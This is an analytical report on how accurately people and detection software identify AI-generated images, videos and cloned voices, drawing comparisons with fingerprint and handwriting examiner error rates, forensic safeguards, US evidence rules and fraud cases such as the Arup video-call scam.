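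If 15% of the doubtful pictures in some stream were synthetic, a "synthetic" verdict from someone with the error rates of Tan and colleagues' participants would raise the chance that a picture was synthetic to 24%. A "real" verdict would lower it to 9%, but the story told about the picture could still be false. Most of the fact-checks in June had nothing to do with AI, and some concerned pictures taken out of context, such as images that supposedly showed protests in Albania.

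An insurer can't use any of these numbers, because they describe fact-checked claims, not what its customers submit. Counting the fakes its staff have caught wouldn't work either, because that leaves out every fake they missed. The formula that worked for fingerprints is too sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate to be reliable here. If handlers with the participants' error rates flagged 38% of photographs, the estimated base rate would be about 7%. But if their real false-alarm rate were 38% instead of 35.8%, the same result would be consistent with no synthetic photographs.

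A random audit would work better. The insurer could pick 500 claims at random, whether or not anyone suspected them, and inspect the damage in person. If five photographs turned out to be synthetic, the estimate would be 1%, with a margin of error from about 0.3% to 2.3%. Auditing only suspicious claims would give the base rate among those claims, which may be many times higher.

The base rate is also uncertain in identity checks. *You shall not pass*, a study of how well people catch travellers using someone else's identity document, estimates that fewer than 1% of passengers have a fake ID, but says that no exact figure exists.

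### When rare things are harder to catch

So far the error rates have stayed fixed while the base rate changed. In practice, a low base rate can also change the error rates, because people tend to miss things they rarely encounter. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in airport baggage screeners looking for weapons and in people looking for cancer in mammograms.

In *The prevalence effect in fingerprint identification* (Growns and Kukucka, 2021), 287 people judged 100 pairs of prints, of which 10%, 50% or 90% matched. People missed more matches when matches were rare and declared more false matches when nonmatches were rare. Both changes came mostly from a shift in the criterion for declaring a match, not from a loss of sensitivity. The effect appeared only among participants who learned after each pair whether they had been right.

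Growns, Dunn and colleagues then repeated the test with 224 people, about half of them forensic science students, and gave everyone feedback:

| Share of pairs that matched | False matches | Missed matches | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 29% | −0.24 |
| 90% | 70% | 13% | −0.90 |

A lower c here means a stronger tendency to answer "match". The students were slightly better than the novices at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, but the prevalence effect was just as large for them. Making participants compare the prints region by region didn't reduce it. In other studies, slowing people down, warning them and letting them correct their answers also largely failed to reduce the effect.

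Only half of these students had any fingerprint training, averaging about five months, so they can't stand in for examiners with ten years in the job. Growns and colleagues cite earlier work in which professional screeners and doctors were as susceptible as novices, which makes it less likely that examiners are immune.

Leaning towards "match" is a sensible way to get more answers right when most pairs match. Participants in the 90% group were right about 81% of the time with their shifted criterion, but would have been right about 69% of the time with the 50% group's error rates. Of the matches they declared, 8% were wrong, compared with 39% in the 50% group. But anyone whose prints didn't match had a 70% chance of a false accusation instead of 45%. The shift also creates the double counting that makes contextual bias harmful in court. An examiner who declares more matches because most suspects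 are guilty has already used the base rate, and a jury that starts from the same belief will use it again.

It is uncertain how far the effect extends to casework or claims handling, where feedback is scarce. Without feedback, Growns and Kukucka's participants didn't adjust to the base rate. Professionals could still pick up an expectation about it, even a wrong one, from colleagues or the police.

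*You shall not pass* found that people made more errors on the rarer type of trial when either mismatched or matching faces made up only 20% of the test. It suggests that real identity checks would go worse, because fakes there are much rarer than 20% and other research links a greater imbalance to a larger effect.

### People who aren't expecting a fake

Tan and colleagues told their participants that some of the images might be AI-generated, and half of them were. Robson and colleagues recommend an equal split because it yields plenty of data on both errors. But it also rewards participants for being suspicious. Fraud victims have usually had less reason for suspicion, because nearly all their earlier calls and photographs were genuine.

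The signal detection model gives a rough idea of what this does to the error rates. Participants had a sensitivity (d′) of 0.76 and almost no leaning either way. If they kept that sensitivity but demanded more evidence before answering "synthetic", they would make fewer false alarms and miss more fakes:

| Shift of the cutoff towards "real", in units of d′ | Synthetic images caught | Real images called synthetic | Likelihood ratio of a "synthetic" verdict |
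|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 36% | 1.8 |
| 1 | 27% | 9% | 3.2 |
| 2 | 5% | 1% | 6 |

The published rates may therefore overstate how often people at work reject genuine photographs and understate how many synthetic ones they let through. When a less suspicious person calls a photograph synthetic, they are also more likely to be right. But at a base rate of 1%, about 94% of such verdicts would be wrong even with the strictest cutoff in the table. In this model, at a base rate of 10%, someone who wanted only to be right as often as possible would set the cutoff so high that they caught fewer than 1% of the fakes. A victim who never questions a voice on the telephone follows much the same policy and is right about nearly every call.

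The model assumes that unsuspecting people notice the same flaws but give them less weight. They may not look for flaws at all, in which case their sensitivity would be lower too. Barrington and colleagues' experiments on cloned voices suggest how large the gap could be. Unwarned listeners accepted a clone as the same person about 80% of the time, while listeners who knew that some voices were artificial missed 39% of the clones. But the two groups answered different questions, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the warning.

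A cleaner experiment is hard to design, because asking people whether material is real warns them that it might be fake. Researchers would have to give people some other task, such as deciding whether to pay a claim, and record who mentioned without being asked that the material might be fake.

Constant suspicion also makes people doubt genuine callers. In Barrington and colleagues' study, warned listeners mistook 32.6% of real voices for clones. If they applied the same scrutiny to 1,000 calls that seemed to come from relatives, one of them a clone, they would have a 61% chance of catching the clone and would wrongly doubt roughly 326 genuine calls.

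## Which safeguards of forensic laboratories would work for synthetic media?

Most forensic laboratory safeguards would help with synthetic media, but a second opinion would help much less than it does with fingerprints. In the 2011 FBI-Noblis study, a second examiner would have caught every false match, because no two examiners made the same one. A convincing synthetic photograph often deceives both people who look at it. Larger groups and detection software can sometimes do better than two people. Checks that don't depend on how an item looks or sounds remain the most reliable as generators improve.

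### Blind verification of fingerprints

In blind verification, a second examiner repeats the work without knowing the first result. This catches errors only if different examiners make different ones.

Independent second examiners catch most false matches on fingerprints. Other examiners compared the six pairs that produced false matches in the 2011 study 143 times in all and never declared a match. With that many comparisons, the true rate at which a second examiner repeats a false match could still be as high as about 2%. *How Reliable Are Latent Fingerprint Examiners?*, a talk on the Miami-Dade study, reports that an independent examiner caught every false match in that study too.

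Examiners miss the same match more often, because a distorted print can mislead many people in the same way. Fifteen of 18 examiners wrongly excluded one such pair. If these errors were independent, two examiners would both exclude a mated pair about 0.3% of the time, but Ulery and colleagues put the actual figure at 0.85%. From a later retest, they estimated that a second examiner would catch 81% of missed matches. At that rate, verifying every exclusion would have cut the missed-match rate from 8.8% to 1.7%. Having examiners recheck their own exclusions months later would have cut it to 2.7%.

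Blind verification would catch fewer errors in handwriting comparison, at least when the writers are very similar, because a second examiner may repeat the first one's mistake. In the handwriting study, eighteen participants made the same false match on one set of twins.

The second examiner also has to be unable to know or guess the first examiner's conclusion. Verifiers can guess it if a laboratory verifies only identifications, so Ulery and colleagues suggest sending them cases with a mix of conclusions. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, describe a European study of firearms casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion. Nobody knew the true answers in those cases, so the study can't show how many of the extra disagreements corrected an error.

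### Two people and one fake

Suppose an insurer has two reviewers who each miss 35% of synthetic photographs, about the rate among Tan and colleagues' participants. If their errors are independent, both will miss 0.35 × 0.35, or about 12%. If the same photographs deceive both, they will both miss 35%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. In general,

chance that both miss = m² + r × m(1 − m)

where m is each reviewer's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical).

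The video experiment in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro, 2026) makes it possible to estimate r. It used 48 videos from each of two collections: AV-Deepfake1M, whose clips last about seven seconds, and the Trusted Media Challenge (TMC), whose clips last about a minute. In each set of 48, 12 videos were authentic and 36 had altered sound, pictures or both. Ten online workers judged each video.

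Individual viewers missed 54.7% of the AV-Deepfake1M fakes and 36.7% of the TMC fakes. The published rates of agreement between viewers imply that two people would both miss about 32% of the AV-Deepfake1M fakes and 19% of the TMC fakes. If their errors were independent, they would both miss about 30% and 13%. The correlation between two viewers' errors is therefore about 0.07 for AV-Deepfake1M and 0.24 for TMC. These estimates are rough because there were few videos and the calculation assumes that the authentic ones varied in difficulty as much as the fakes. With correlations in that range, the insurer's two reviewers would both miss about 14% to 18% of synthetic photographs.

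Tan and colleagues' results suggest a similar figure. Even if people's errors were independent within each generator's pictures, two people would both miss about 15% of the whole set because some generators are harder to detect than others. A second reviewer helps least against the best fakes, since two people would both miss at least 27% of the pictures from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the hardest generator to detect.

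The insurer also needs a rule for disagreements. Suppose each reviewer wrongly flags 36% of real photographs, again about the rate in Tan and colleagues' experiment, and that all errors are independent:

| Who must call the photograph synthetic | Synthetic photographs missed | Real photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | 35% | 36% |
| Either of two reviewers | 12% | 59% |
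| Both of two reviewers | 58% | 13% |

Either two-person rule raises sensitivity (d′) from 0.74 to 0.93, but each reduces one type of error by increasing the other. The insurer could instead investigate every disagreement, as a fingerprint laboratory might, but these reviewers would disagree about 46% of all photographs. Fingerprint laboratories can investigate conflicting conclusions because their examiners contradict each other far less often.

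### Larger groups

A majority vote helps when most people tend to judge an item correctly and does harm when most tend to get it wrong. Soprano and colleagues' experiment shows both effects. In *SynCred-Bench* (2026), 20 students judged still images, 100 synthetic and 100 real, of things like certificates, notices and receipts, with five students per image.

| Test | Fakes missed by individuals | Fakes missed by the majority | Real items flagged by individuals | Real items flagged by the majority |
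|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soprano and colleagues, AV-Deepfake1M | 54.7% | 72.2% | 22.5% | 8.3% |
| Soprano and colleagues, TMC | 36.7% | 44.4% | 22.5% | 8.3% |
| *SynCred-Bench* | 39.8% | 37.0% | 35.8% | 27.0% |

For AV-Deepfake1M, the majority did worse on fakes because each viewer was wrong about them more often than right. Independent errors would have produced a miss rate of 73%, almost exactly the observed rate. For TMC, independent errors would have produced a miss rate of only 29%, so shared mistakes explain much of the observed 44%. Viewers missed 58% of the TMC videos in which both sound and picture were altered, but only 23% of those in which only the picture was altered. Ties also counted as "authentic", which raised the miss rate in both sets.

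Voting reduced both kinds of error among the students in *SynCred-Bench*. Their d′ rose from about 0.6 to 0.9, but groups of five still missed more than a third of the fake documents.

Older experiments on face-swap videos gave more encouraging results. In 2022, Groh and colleagues found that a crowd's consensus correctly classified 74% of videos in one group and 80% in another, according to Josephs, Fosco and Oliva in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*. In their own experiments, published in 2024, individuals caught 73% of fakes and wrongly flagged 28% of real videos, while the majority correctly classified 84% of videos. The researchers had removed any fake that looked indistinguishable from the real face, which would have made the task easier for a crowd.

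Josephs and colleagues suggest that group verdicts hold up well under poor viewing conditions. When only a fifth of the videos that people saw were fake, individuals caught 55% of the fakes, while the consensus was right 82% of the time. That may have been little better than calling every video real, which would have been right 80% of the time if a fifth of the videos scored were fake. When the researchers blurred the videos, the accuracy of the consensus fell to 72%.

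People in these experiments voted without talking to each other. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (Elmas, 2026) studied a Reddit community, r/RealOrAI, whose members discuss whether pictures and videos are real. Some members challenge the others with items whose origin they already know. A bot scores the community's opinion after 12 hours and then publishes the answer.

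The community correctly judged 72.3% of 285 such posts. It missed 24 of the 119 AI-generated items (20%) and wrongly flagged 55 of the 166 real ones (33%), which gives a d′ of about 1.3. Members choose what to post, and the correct answer comes from the person who posted the item, so these rates may not apply to pictures in general. The community's odds of calling a real item AI-generated rose by about 16% a month over the year studied. Accuracy on AI-generated items rose at a similar pace, so overall accuracy didn't clearly change.

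In a discussion, unlike a vote, a single member who finds the original source can persuade everyone else. Only 4% of the individual comments that Elmas analysed mentioned tracing an item to its source, but 21% of the bot's summaries of discussions did. Part of this gap arises because most of the summaries covered requests for help, where finding the source doesn't spoil a game. Still, the difference suggests that a team of reviewers should first record their verdicts separately, so that nobody copies a colleague's mistake, and then share what they have found.

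### Pooling people with detectors

If people and software make different mistakes, combining them could work better than adding more people. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) ran the largest direct test of this in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*. The project began when an American judge asked them to make a deepfake of him chopping wood. Detection software couldn't correctly classify the fakes, perhaps because the camera moved and his face was often small or partly hidden.

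The researchers used two collections of videos, each half real and half fake. DF40 consists of fairly clear videos from YouTube. For CharadesDF, volunteers filmed themselves at home doing everyday things such as drinking coffee, and the researchers swapped their faces using publicly available tools. They recruited 200 people, 100 for each collection, and asked each person to rate 60 videos from "definitely authentic" to "definitely a deepfake". They also trained 32 detector designs on three sets of examples, producing 95 working detectors.

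Afterwards they pooled the ratings of each video, about six from people and 95 from detectors, and gave more weight to judges who had been accurate on other videos. Finally, they averaged the pooled scores of the people and the detectors, weighting the two equally.

| Judge | Accuracy on DF40 | Accuracy on CharadesDF |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| One detector | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| People pooled | 89.0% | 92.8% |
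| Detectors pooled | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| People and detectors combined | 94.1% | 92.4% |

Adding the detectors to the group of people improved performance by 5 percentage points on DF40 but did not help on the home videos, because the detectors did poorly there even when pooled. Most of the improvement over a single person came from asking several people, which worked here because most viewers were right about most videos.

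Postiglione and colleagues emphasise that the combination eliminated confident errors, meaning scores more than 0.7 from the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. Individuals made such errors on 17% to 19% of videos, and groups with pooled scores made them on 1% to 2%. But averaging two scores pulls extreme values towards the middle, which can make a wrong answer less confident without making it correct. The combination was still wrong about 6% of DF40 videos and 8% of the home videos.

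They also found no video on which the pooled judgments of people and of detectors were both confidently wrong, and concluded that the two groups' errors were independent. There were too few of these errors to tell. On DF40, people alone were confidently wrong on 19 videos and the detectors alone on one. If the errors were independent, the chance of an overlap would have been about 2%. The direction of the errors is more informative. Most of the people's confident errors were fakes that they took for real, while all of the detectors' were real videos that they flagged as fake.

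An office copying this method would need past cases with known answers to decide whose judgment should get more weight. It would also have to test how well its detector works on the kind of material the office handles. In *SynCred-Bench*, the commercial detector Hive AI caught 75.2% of the synthetic documents and flagged only 0.9% of the real ones, so giving students' judgments equal weight could easily have made the results worse. A free detector in the same test caught slightly more fakes (78.7%) but flagged 69.1% of the real documents.

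### When people see the detector's answer

Postiglione and colleagues combined the scores by calculation, so nobody in their experiment saw a detector's answer. In an office, a person usually reads the detector's output and then decides. Josephs and colleagues cite two experiments in which this worked badly. In Groh and colleagues' study, people adjusted their answers after only 24% of the model's suggestions and switched sides after 12%. In a study by Boyd and colleagues, people who could see advice from a model that was 90% accurate were only 63% accurate.

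Josephs and colleagues then tested whether a more vivid warning would help. They showed 298 people the verdict of a supposed model, either as text or as a version of the video in which fake faces rippled and warped. People who saw the distorted faces changed their answers more often and were more accurate on fakes of medium and high difficulty. But the supposed model was always right, because the researchers had supplied the correct answers as its verdicts. A real detector would sometimes distort a genuine face, and a more persuasive warning would then do more harm.

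Participants who were confident in their own judgment were less likely to take the detector's advice, but their actual accuracy did not affect whether they took it. Casu and colleagues' experiments also found the opposite problem, that people follow wrong advice. An office can guard against both problems by having reviewers record their own verdict before they see the detector's, and then combining the two by a fixed rule that it has tested on known cases.

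### Room for "inconclusive"

Examiners who are allowed to answer "inconclusive" don't have to guess. In a 2023 firearms proficiency test that Scurich and Albright analyse, about a fifth of the answers on the harder bullets were false matches. A professional committee investigated the errors and found that some examiners had guessed because they misunderstood their laboratory's policy on inconclusive answers. One thought the laboratory no longer allowed them.

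An "unsure" option helps only if people can tell when they are likely to be wrong. To some extent they can, since participants in Postiglione and colleagues' study were noticeably more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. But their confidence in their own ability before the test didn't predict their accuracy, so it is better to ask reviewers how sure they are about each item than how good they are at the job. Participants were also overconfident when they called a video real, so reviewers would let many convincing fakes through without choosing "unsure".

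Abstention is a safeguard only when it leads to another source of evidence. When a claims handler marks a photograph "unsure", for example, the insurer could inspect the car. If the insurer instead pays every such claim, an "unsure" on a synthetic photograph has the same result as a miss, and if it refuses them all, an "unsure" on a real photograph has the same result as a false alarm.

### Deciding what the analyst sees, and when

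Laboratories can protect examiners from contextual bias by withholding irrelevant information, such as a confession. Other information is useful but can also bias the examiner, so some laboratories use sequential unmasking. The examiner studies the unknown sample and writes down what they see before looking at the reference sample and any relevant facts about the case. Any later change must stay visible in the record. This makes it harder to do what the FBI's examiners did in the Mayfield case, when they used a clear print to "find" features in a murky one.

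For a suspected voice clone, the analyst could describe the questioned recording before listening to genuine recordings of the speaker. For a photograph, the analyst could list any flaws and give a provisional verdict from the file alone. A colleague would then reveal the date, the camera type and the location given by the claimant, followed by the detector's result. Someone else would consider the claimant's history.

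Recording the examiner's first answer matters as much as showing the image before its context. Heikkilä's students first judged each image on its own, and many of their answers changed once they saw it in a post. If an office kept only the final answer, showing the image first would achieve little.

Requests can also suggest an answer. Scurich and Albright quote forms with the request "please match these bullets to this gun" and database leads with instructions for the examiner to confirm a match. An investigator who asks an analyst to "confirm that this video is fake" makes the same mistake.

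Some context is impossible to hide because it is part of the item. An analyst who listens to a whole scam call will hear the request for gift cards. A colleague could extract a few neutral sentences for the analyst, but that would leave less speech to work with. Hiding context also takes at least two people, so a shopkeeper deciding alone on a refund could not do it.

### Proficiency tests that go out of date

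A proficiency test measures how well an individual examiner does on samples with known answers. Scurich and Albright argue that the tests should cover a range of difficulty, count every answer, including inconclusive ones, be equally hard for everybody, and contain no hints.

The 2023 firearms test fell short on several of these points. None of the four questioned bullets came from the known gun, but some examiners assumed that at least one had to match. Almost half of the answers on the three harder bullets were "inconclusive", which the organisers scored as correct. The bullets also varied between test kits. One laboratory bought two sets and found marks clear enough for a conclusion in only one. False-match rates in this provider's firearms tests are usually 1% or less, and its president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make tests easier.

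Tests of synthetic media avoid the problem of uneven kits, because every candidate can receive identical files, but their results go out of date, which is a worse problem. Tan and colleagues' participants would have done well on a test that used only the two easiest generators, yet they missed about half of the pictures from the hardest. An employee who passed the easier test last year may have no useful skill against this year's fakes. *SynCred-Bench* took all its synthetic images from one OpenAI generator, gpt-image-2, which it described as the only one able to make such documents at the time. The test will need new images as soon as a competing generator can make them too.

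To keep a test current, the organisers would have to add items from each important generator soon after its release, including real photographs partly altered with AI. They should make several versions of each fake and keep the most convincing, as a fraudster would. They would also need new genuine items, taken with the same kinds of phone and sent through the same apps as in real work. Otherwise candidates could learn to recognise which collection an item came from. A small secret set that never changes would help the organisers tell whether a score fell because staff got worse or because the new fakes are harder.

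Each person would have to judge many items. For someone who misses 35% of fakes, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points on a test with 50 fakes and about 7 points with 200. An employer could spread the fakes over the year by mixing them into ordinary work, as the Houston laboratory does with its blind tests. This should be easier with insurance claims, many of which are fully electronic.

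A certificate should state the date and name the generators in the test, because the score may not hold for newer ones.

### Checks that don't depend on looking or listening

C2PA, an industry standard for provenance records, uses digital signatures to show whether anyone has tampered with them. Some generators also add a watermark, a hidden signal that software can detect. Neither check relies on a person judging whether an image looks real, so more realistic images don't by themselves make the checks less reliable.

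Both have gaps. Elmas notes that social media sites often strip provenance data from files, and that many items never had any. A missing record is therefore weak evidence that a picture is synthetic. Elmas also cites research by Yao and Juarez in which attackers who knew how the system worked removed or forged such signals in more than 80% of attempts.

A genuine record can mislead too. If somebody photographs a synthetic picture on a screen, the camera may correctly record that it took the photograph. A claimant can also submit an authentic picture of somebody else's dented car. *SynCred-Bench* points out that a claim can be false even when its image is real, or true even when its image is generated.

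For telephone fraud, the simplest check is to hang up and call back on a known number. For example, a finance clerk who gets a call in the chief executive's voice asking for an urgent transfer can end the call and dial the number in the company directory. This check works however good the clone is, which is important because clones usually fooled the unwarned listeners in Barrington and colleagues' experiment.

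A call-back works only if the clerk uses a number that the caller did not supply and the fraudster has not taken over the executive's phone or diverted its calls. The executive may not answer, and fraudsters often insist that there is no time to wait, so the company needs a rule that no transfer goes out until somebody has confirmed it. A call-back also confirms only who made the request. If the chief executive ordered the transfer because of a forged invoice, the clerk will get a truthful "yes" and the money will still go to the fraudster. The method does not carry over to an anonymous video of a shooting, because there is no equivalent number to call.

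## What weight should courts and fraud investigators give to a person's verdict?

A person's opinion that a photograph or recording is synthetic is a good reason to investigate, but it is seldom enough to settle the question. American courts expect an expert witness to use a tested method, and an expert on synthetic media can rarely point to a test that covers the newest generators. Courts expect much less of an ordinary witness who says "that's my brother's voice", although voice cloning has made that kind of evidence much weaker. Fraud investigators don't have to follow these rules, but they have reason to be just as cautious, because in the documented cases people usually exposed the fake by comparing it with something else.

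### How American courts came to ask for error rates

For much of the twentieth century, many American courts admitted a scientific method if specialists in its field generally accepted it. This was an easy test for fingerprints, because the specialists were fingerprint examiners. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal trial judges to check for themselves whether scientific testimony was reliable. Koehler (2018), in *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence*, lists the questions a judge may consider:

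- Has anyone tested the method?
- Have researchers published it after review by their peers?
- What is its error rate?
- Do standards and controls govern its use?
- Does the scientific community generally accept it?

Since 2000, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has required expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. A 2023 amendment added that the side calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these conditions. Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had been leaving doubts about these conditions for the jury to weigh.

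For years, judges rarely pressed forensic examiners on these questions. In 2009 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found little rigorous research behind many forensic methods other than DNA analysis. It warned that ACE-V, the usual fingerprint procedure, didn't guard against bias or ensure that two examiners would reach the same conclusion. It also called the courts "utterly ineffective" at making forensic scientists test their claims.

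In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) told judges that a method has "foundational validity" only if studies show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate under conditions appropriate to its intended use. A method that depends on human judgment needs more than one black-box study. The council found only one suitable study of firearms examination, with an error rate of 1 in 66 that could be as high as 1 in 46, and argued that jurors should hear those figures. Koehler doubted that any court had given jurors this information.

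Prosecutors and forensic organisations objected. The FBI said the council had ignored many published studies, and a regional association of forensic scientists argued that examiners' daily experience was also a measure of reliability. The president of the National District Attorneys Association argued that fingerprint and handwriting comparison were partly "technical" knowledge and so didn't have to meet *Daubert*'s standard for science. That argument was already weak in 2016, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1999 that judges must also check the reliability of technical experts, although they may choose which criteria suit the field. The appeal to experience isn't much stronger, since examiners rarely find out whether they were right in real cases.

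Without published error rates, jurors have to guess. Koehler describes a survey in which people estimated the chance that an examiner would make a mistake. For document examiners, the median guess was 1 in 100,000. In the 2022 black-box study of handwriting, examiners made false matches in about 1 in 32 comparisons of writing by different people.

### What followed for fingerprints and handwriting

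Courts kept admitting fingerprint testimony. In January 2002 a federal judge in Philadelphia barred examiners from telling a jury that two prints matched, but reversed himself two months later. In 2016 PCAST accepted the method as valid but said jurors should know that false matches could be as common as 1 in 306 according to the FBI-Noblis study, or 1 in 18 according to the Miami-Dade study.

Forensic examiners have had to make more limited claims, however. Some used to testify that their method had a zero error rate, but in 2018 the Department of Justice told its fingerprint examiners not to say this or claim that a print came from one person to the exclusion of everyone else.

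Handwriting examiners have met more resistance in court. In 1999 a federal judge in Boston let an examiner point out similarities and differences between two samples but not say who had written them. In 2016 a federal judge in New York excluded a handwriting expert's opinion that a signature was forged, because the expert's method failed nearly every part of the *Daubert* test. Other courts have continued to admit full opinions about authorship. Lawyers can now argue over the error rate measured in the 2022 study, but that study contained no signatures, and many of these disputes are about signatures.

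### An expert who says a recording is synthetic

If an analyst tells a court that a video is synthetic, the judge first needs to know which methods the analyst used. The analyst may have studied the shadows, read the metadata (the information stored in the file about its date, device and edits), run a detector and measured the scene. These are four separate methods, and validating one doesn't validate the others.

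The error rate is the hardest question because a measured rate applies only to the generators tested, and usually nobody knows which generator, if any, made the disputed video. Rettinger and colleagues tested an investigator who scored high, but PCAST would probably not have accepted one person's score in one study as proof of a valid method. PCAST also required test conditions to match the intended use, which would rule out most older studies of synthetic media, however well they were run.

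Specialists disagree about whether a reliable detection method is possible. The evidence committee heard from a panel on deepfakes in Boston on 15 October 2026. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Shira Anderson, a lawyer at OpenAI, told the committee she doesn't believe a scientific method for detecting AI images will exist. Devin Norder of Meta said people can't distinguish the output of recent models from authentic media. Both work on provenance records or watermarks, so they know the subject well but also have a professional interest in the alternative to detection. Anderson's prediction is more pessimistic than some current results, such as Hive AI's in *SynCred-Bench*, although a court couldn't assume that the detector would do as well with a new generator.

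The 1999 compromise on handwriting is a poor fit for synthetic media. Under it, a judge could let an analyst show the jury that two shadows point in different directions, but not conclude that the video is synthetic. That leaves the conclusion to jurors, who are even less able to reach it. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier gave 28 images, videos, audio clips and texts to 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), participants did slightly worse than chance overall, and legal training gave them no advantage. They were also most confident about the type of media they judged worst.

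Expert testimony is more reliable when it rests on facts that don't depend on how real an item looks. An analyst may find the original photograph used to make a fake, or show that a building in the background didn't exist on the claimed date. A court can check such a finding directly, and the finding remains sound even if generators improve. The analyst should state it separately from any general impression that the item looks artificial, so the court can accept one and reject the other.

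### How forensic practitioners work now

Under *Daubert*, courts also consider whether a method has standards. A fingerprint examiner can usually show the court a written procedure that defines each conclusion. In *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit*, MacDermott surveyed people in digital forensics and related fields and found that 86% either had no guidance on deepfakes from their employer or didn't know of any. MacDermott reports that many practitioners rely on trial and error instead.

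Few of the respondents had much practice with deepfakes. They were asked how many of their cases had required deepfake analysis, and of the 28 who gave a number, 21 answered zero and one answered ten. Their opinions of detection software were mostly poor or mixed, with 14 people calling it ineffective and only nine calling it reasonably effective.

These results are weak evidence about police forensic units. Only 13 of the 59 participants worked in law enforcement or government, compared with 17 academics, and 46 were in the United Kingdom. MacDermott's presentation doesn't report the police answers separately, and some participants who "didn't know of any" guidance may have had employers with guidance they had never seen. Still, an analyst with no written procedure would struggle to convince a judge that another laboratory would have reached the same conclusion.

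### Witnesses who recognise a voice

Evidence has to be authentic before it can prove anything. Under Rule 901, the side offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the recording is what that side says it is, even if the judge isn't persuaded.

Ordinary witnesses can give this evidence without training. A colleague who knows someone's handwriting may identify it, as long as the colleague didn't become familiar with it for the lawsuit. The rule for voices is looser. A witness may identify a voice after hearing it at any time, as long as the circumstances connect it with the speaker. A police officer who first heard a suspect in an interview can therefore identify him later on a recording, without being asked for an error rate.

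HaystackID's *New Court Case Exemplifies Evidentiary Challenges with Deepfakes* describes an appeal that shows how little Rule 901 requires. Two people serving 22 and 27 years in prison argued that the trial court should have excluded a compilation of video footage because, they said, the victim's aunt had deleted parts of it to protect another relative. A divided court of appeals upheld their convictions, finding that the circumstances surrounding the footage met the rule's "low bar". The same bar would apply if someone claimed that AI had made a video, though nobody did in this case.

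The rule made sense when the only other explanation was that a different person had spoken. Barrington and colleagues' listeners accepted about 11% of similar-sounding strangers as the same person, but about 80% of clones. If they had recognised the real speaker every time, a "yes" would be about nine times as likely for the real speaker as for a similar-sounding stranger, but only 1.25 times as likely as for a clone.

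Those listeners didn't know the speakers, but there is little evidence that a mother would do better with her own son's voice. In López-Jareño and colleagues' test, recognising a celebrity's voice made no significant difference. Familiarity may even make a good clone more convincing, because the clone sounds like someone the listener knows.

Someone who knows the speaker's voice can still help when nobody suggests that the recording is synthetic. For example, a sister can help settle which of her two brothers left a voicemail. But if the accused brother says somebody cloned his voice, her opinion on that point is nearly worthless, and the court should ask who had the phone and where the file came from.

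A witness who was in the room when somebody spoke remembers the event, not just the voice. Starling Lab's *This Isn't Our First Rodeo* (2026) summarises a talk in which the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn pointed out that some judges already accept a witness's authentication only if the witness was at the scene. Most judges don't read the rules this way, but they could without any rule change.

The evidence rules already contain a version of the call-back check. If someone dials a number assigned to a particular person, and whoever answers gives that person's name, this can be enough to show who was speaking. It is not enough for an incoming caller just to give a name. The rule-makers drew this distinction decades before voice cloning, and it is more useful now.

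### Three fakes and how people caught them

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a 2025 ruling in a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, Judge Victoria Kolakowski concluded from watching a video that it was a deepfake. The plaintiffs, who had no lawyer, had submitted it as a witness's statement. The witness's voice was flat and disjointed, her face was fuzzy and showed little emotion, and she twitched and repeated the same expressions every few seconds. The judge could also compare the video with a genuine exhibit in which the real woman appeared. Kolakowski dismissed the whole case in September. The plaintiffs complained that she suspected AI but hadn't proved it, and in November she refused to reconsider.

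The judge was probably right, but her success doesn't show that judges can generally catch fakes by eye. The video had glaring faults, and a convincing fake might have gone undetected, leaving no record of the error.

The finance worker in the Hong Kong video-call fraud also suspected a scam at first. In January 2024 he received a message at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, about a secret transaction. It was supposedly from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. His doubts faded after a video call with people who looked and sounded like the finance chief and other colleagues. According to the Hong Kong police, everyone else on the call was fake. He made 15 transfers, worth HK$200 million (about $25 million), to five bank accounts.

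The worker at first suspected fraud because the request was strange, and he was right. He dropped his suspicion because he recognised the faces and voices, which is the kind of evidence an ordinary witness can give under Rule 901. He discovered the fraud only when he checked with the head office.

In refund disputes, the seller often knows the goods better than any image analyst would. In November 2025, a buyer sent a Chinese crab seller, Gao Jing, videos and asked for a refund, claiming that most of the crabs had arrived dead. The numbers of male and female crabs changed from one video to the next, and one crab had nine legs. Gao reported the buyer to the police, who found that the videos were fake and detained the buyer for eight days.

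Gao had an advantage over the clothes seller in Xiao's report, whose customer got the refund anyway. The crab videos contradicted each other, and anyone could confirm this by counting. If a seller can show the platform such a contradiction, its staff don't have to rely on the seller's judgment.

### How much an investigator's verdict should count

An insurer can question a claim without satisfying *Daubert*, but it still needs to know how much weight to give a claims handler's opinion.

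Suppose 1 in 10 photographs in a group of doubtful insurance claims is synthetic, and two people with the error rates of Tan and colleagues' participants both call the same photograph synthetic. If their errors are independent, the chance that they are right is only about 27%, so an insurer that accused such claimants of fraud would usually be wrong.

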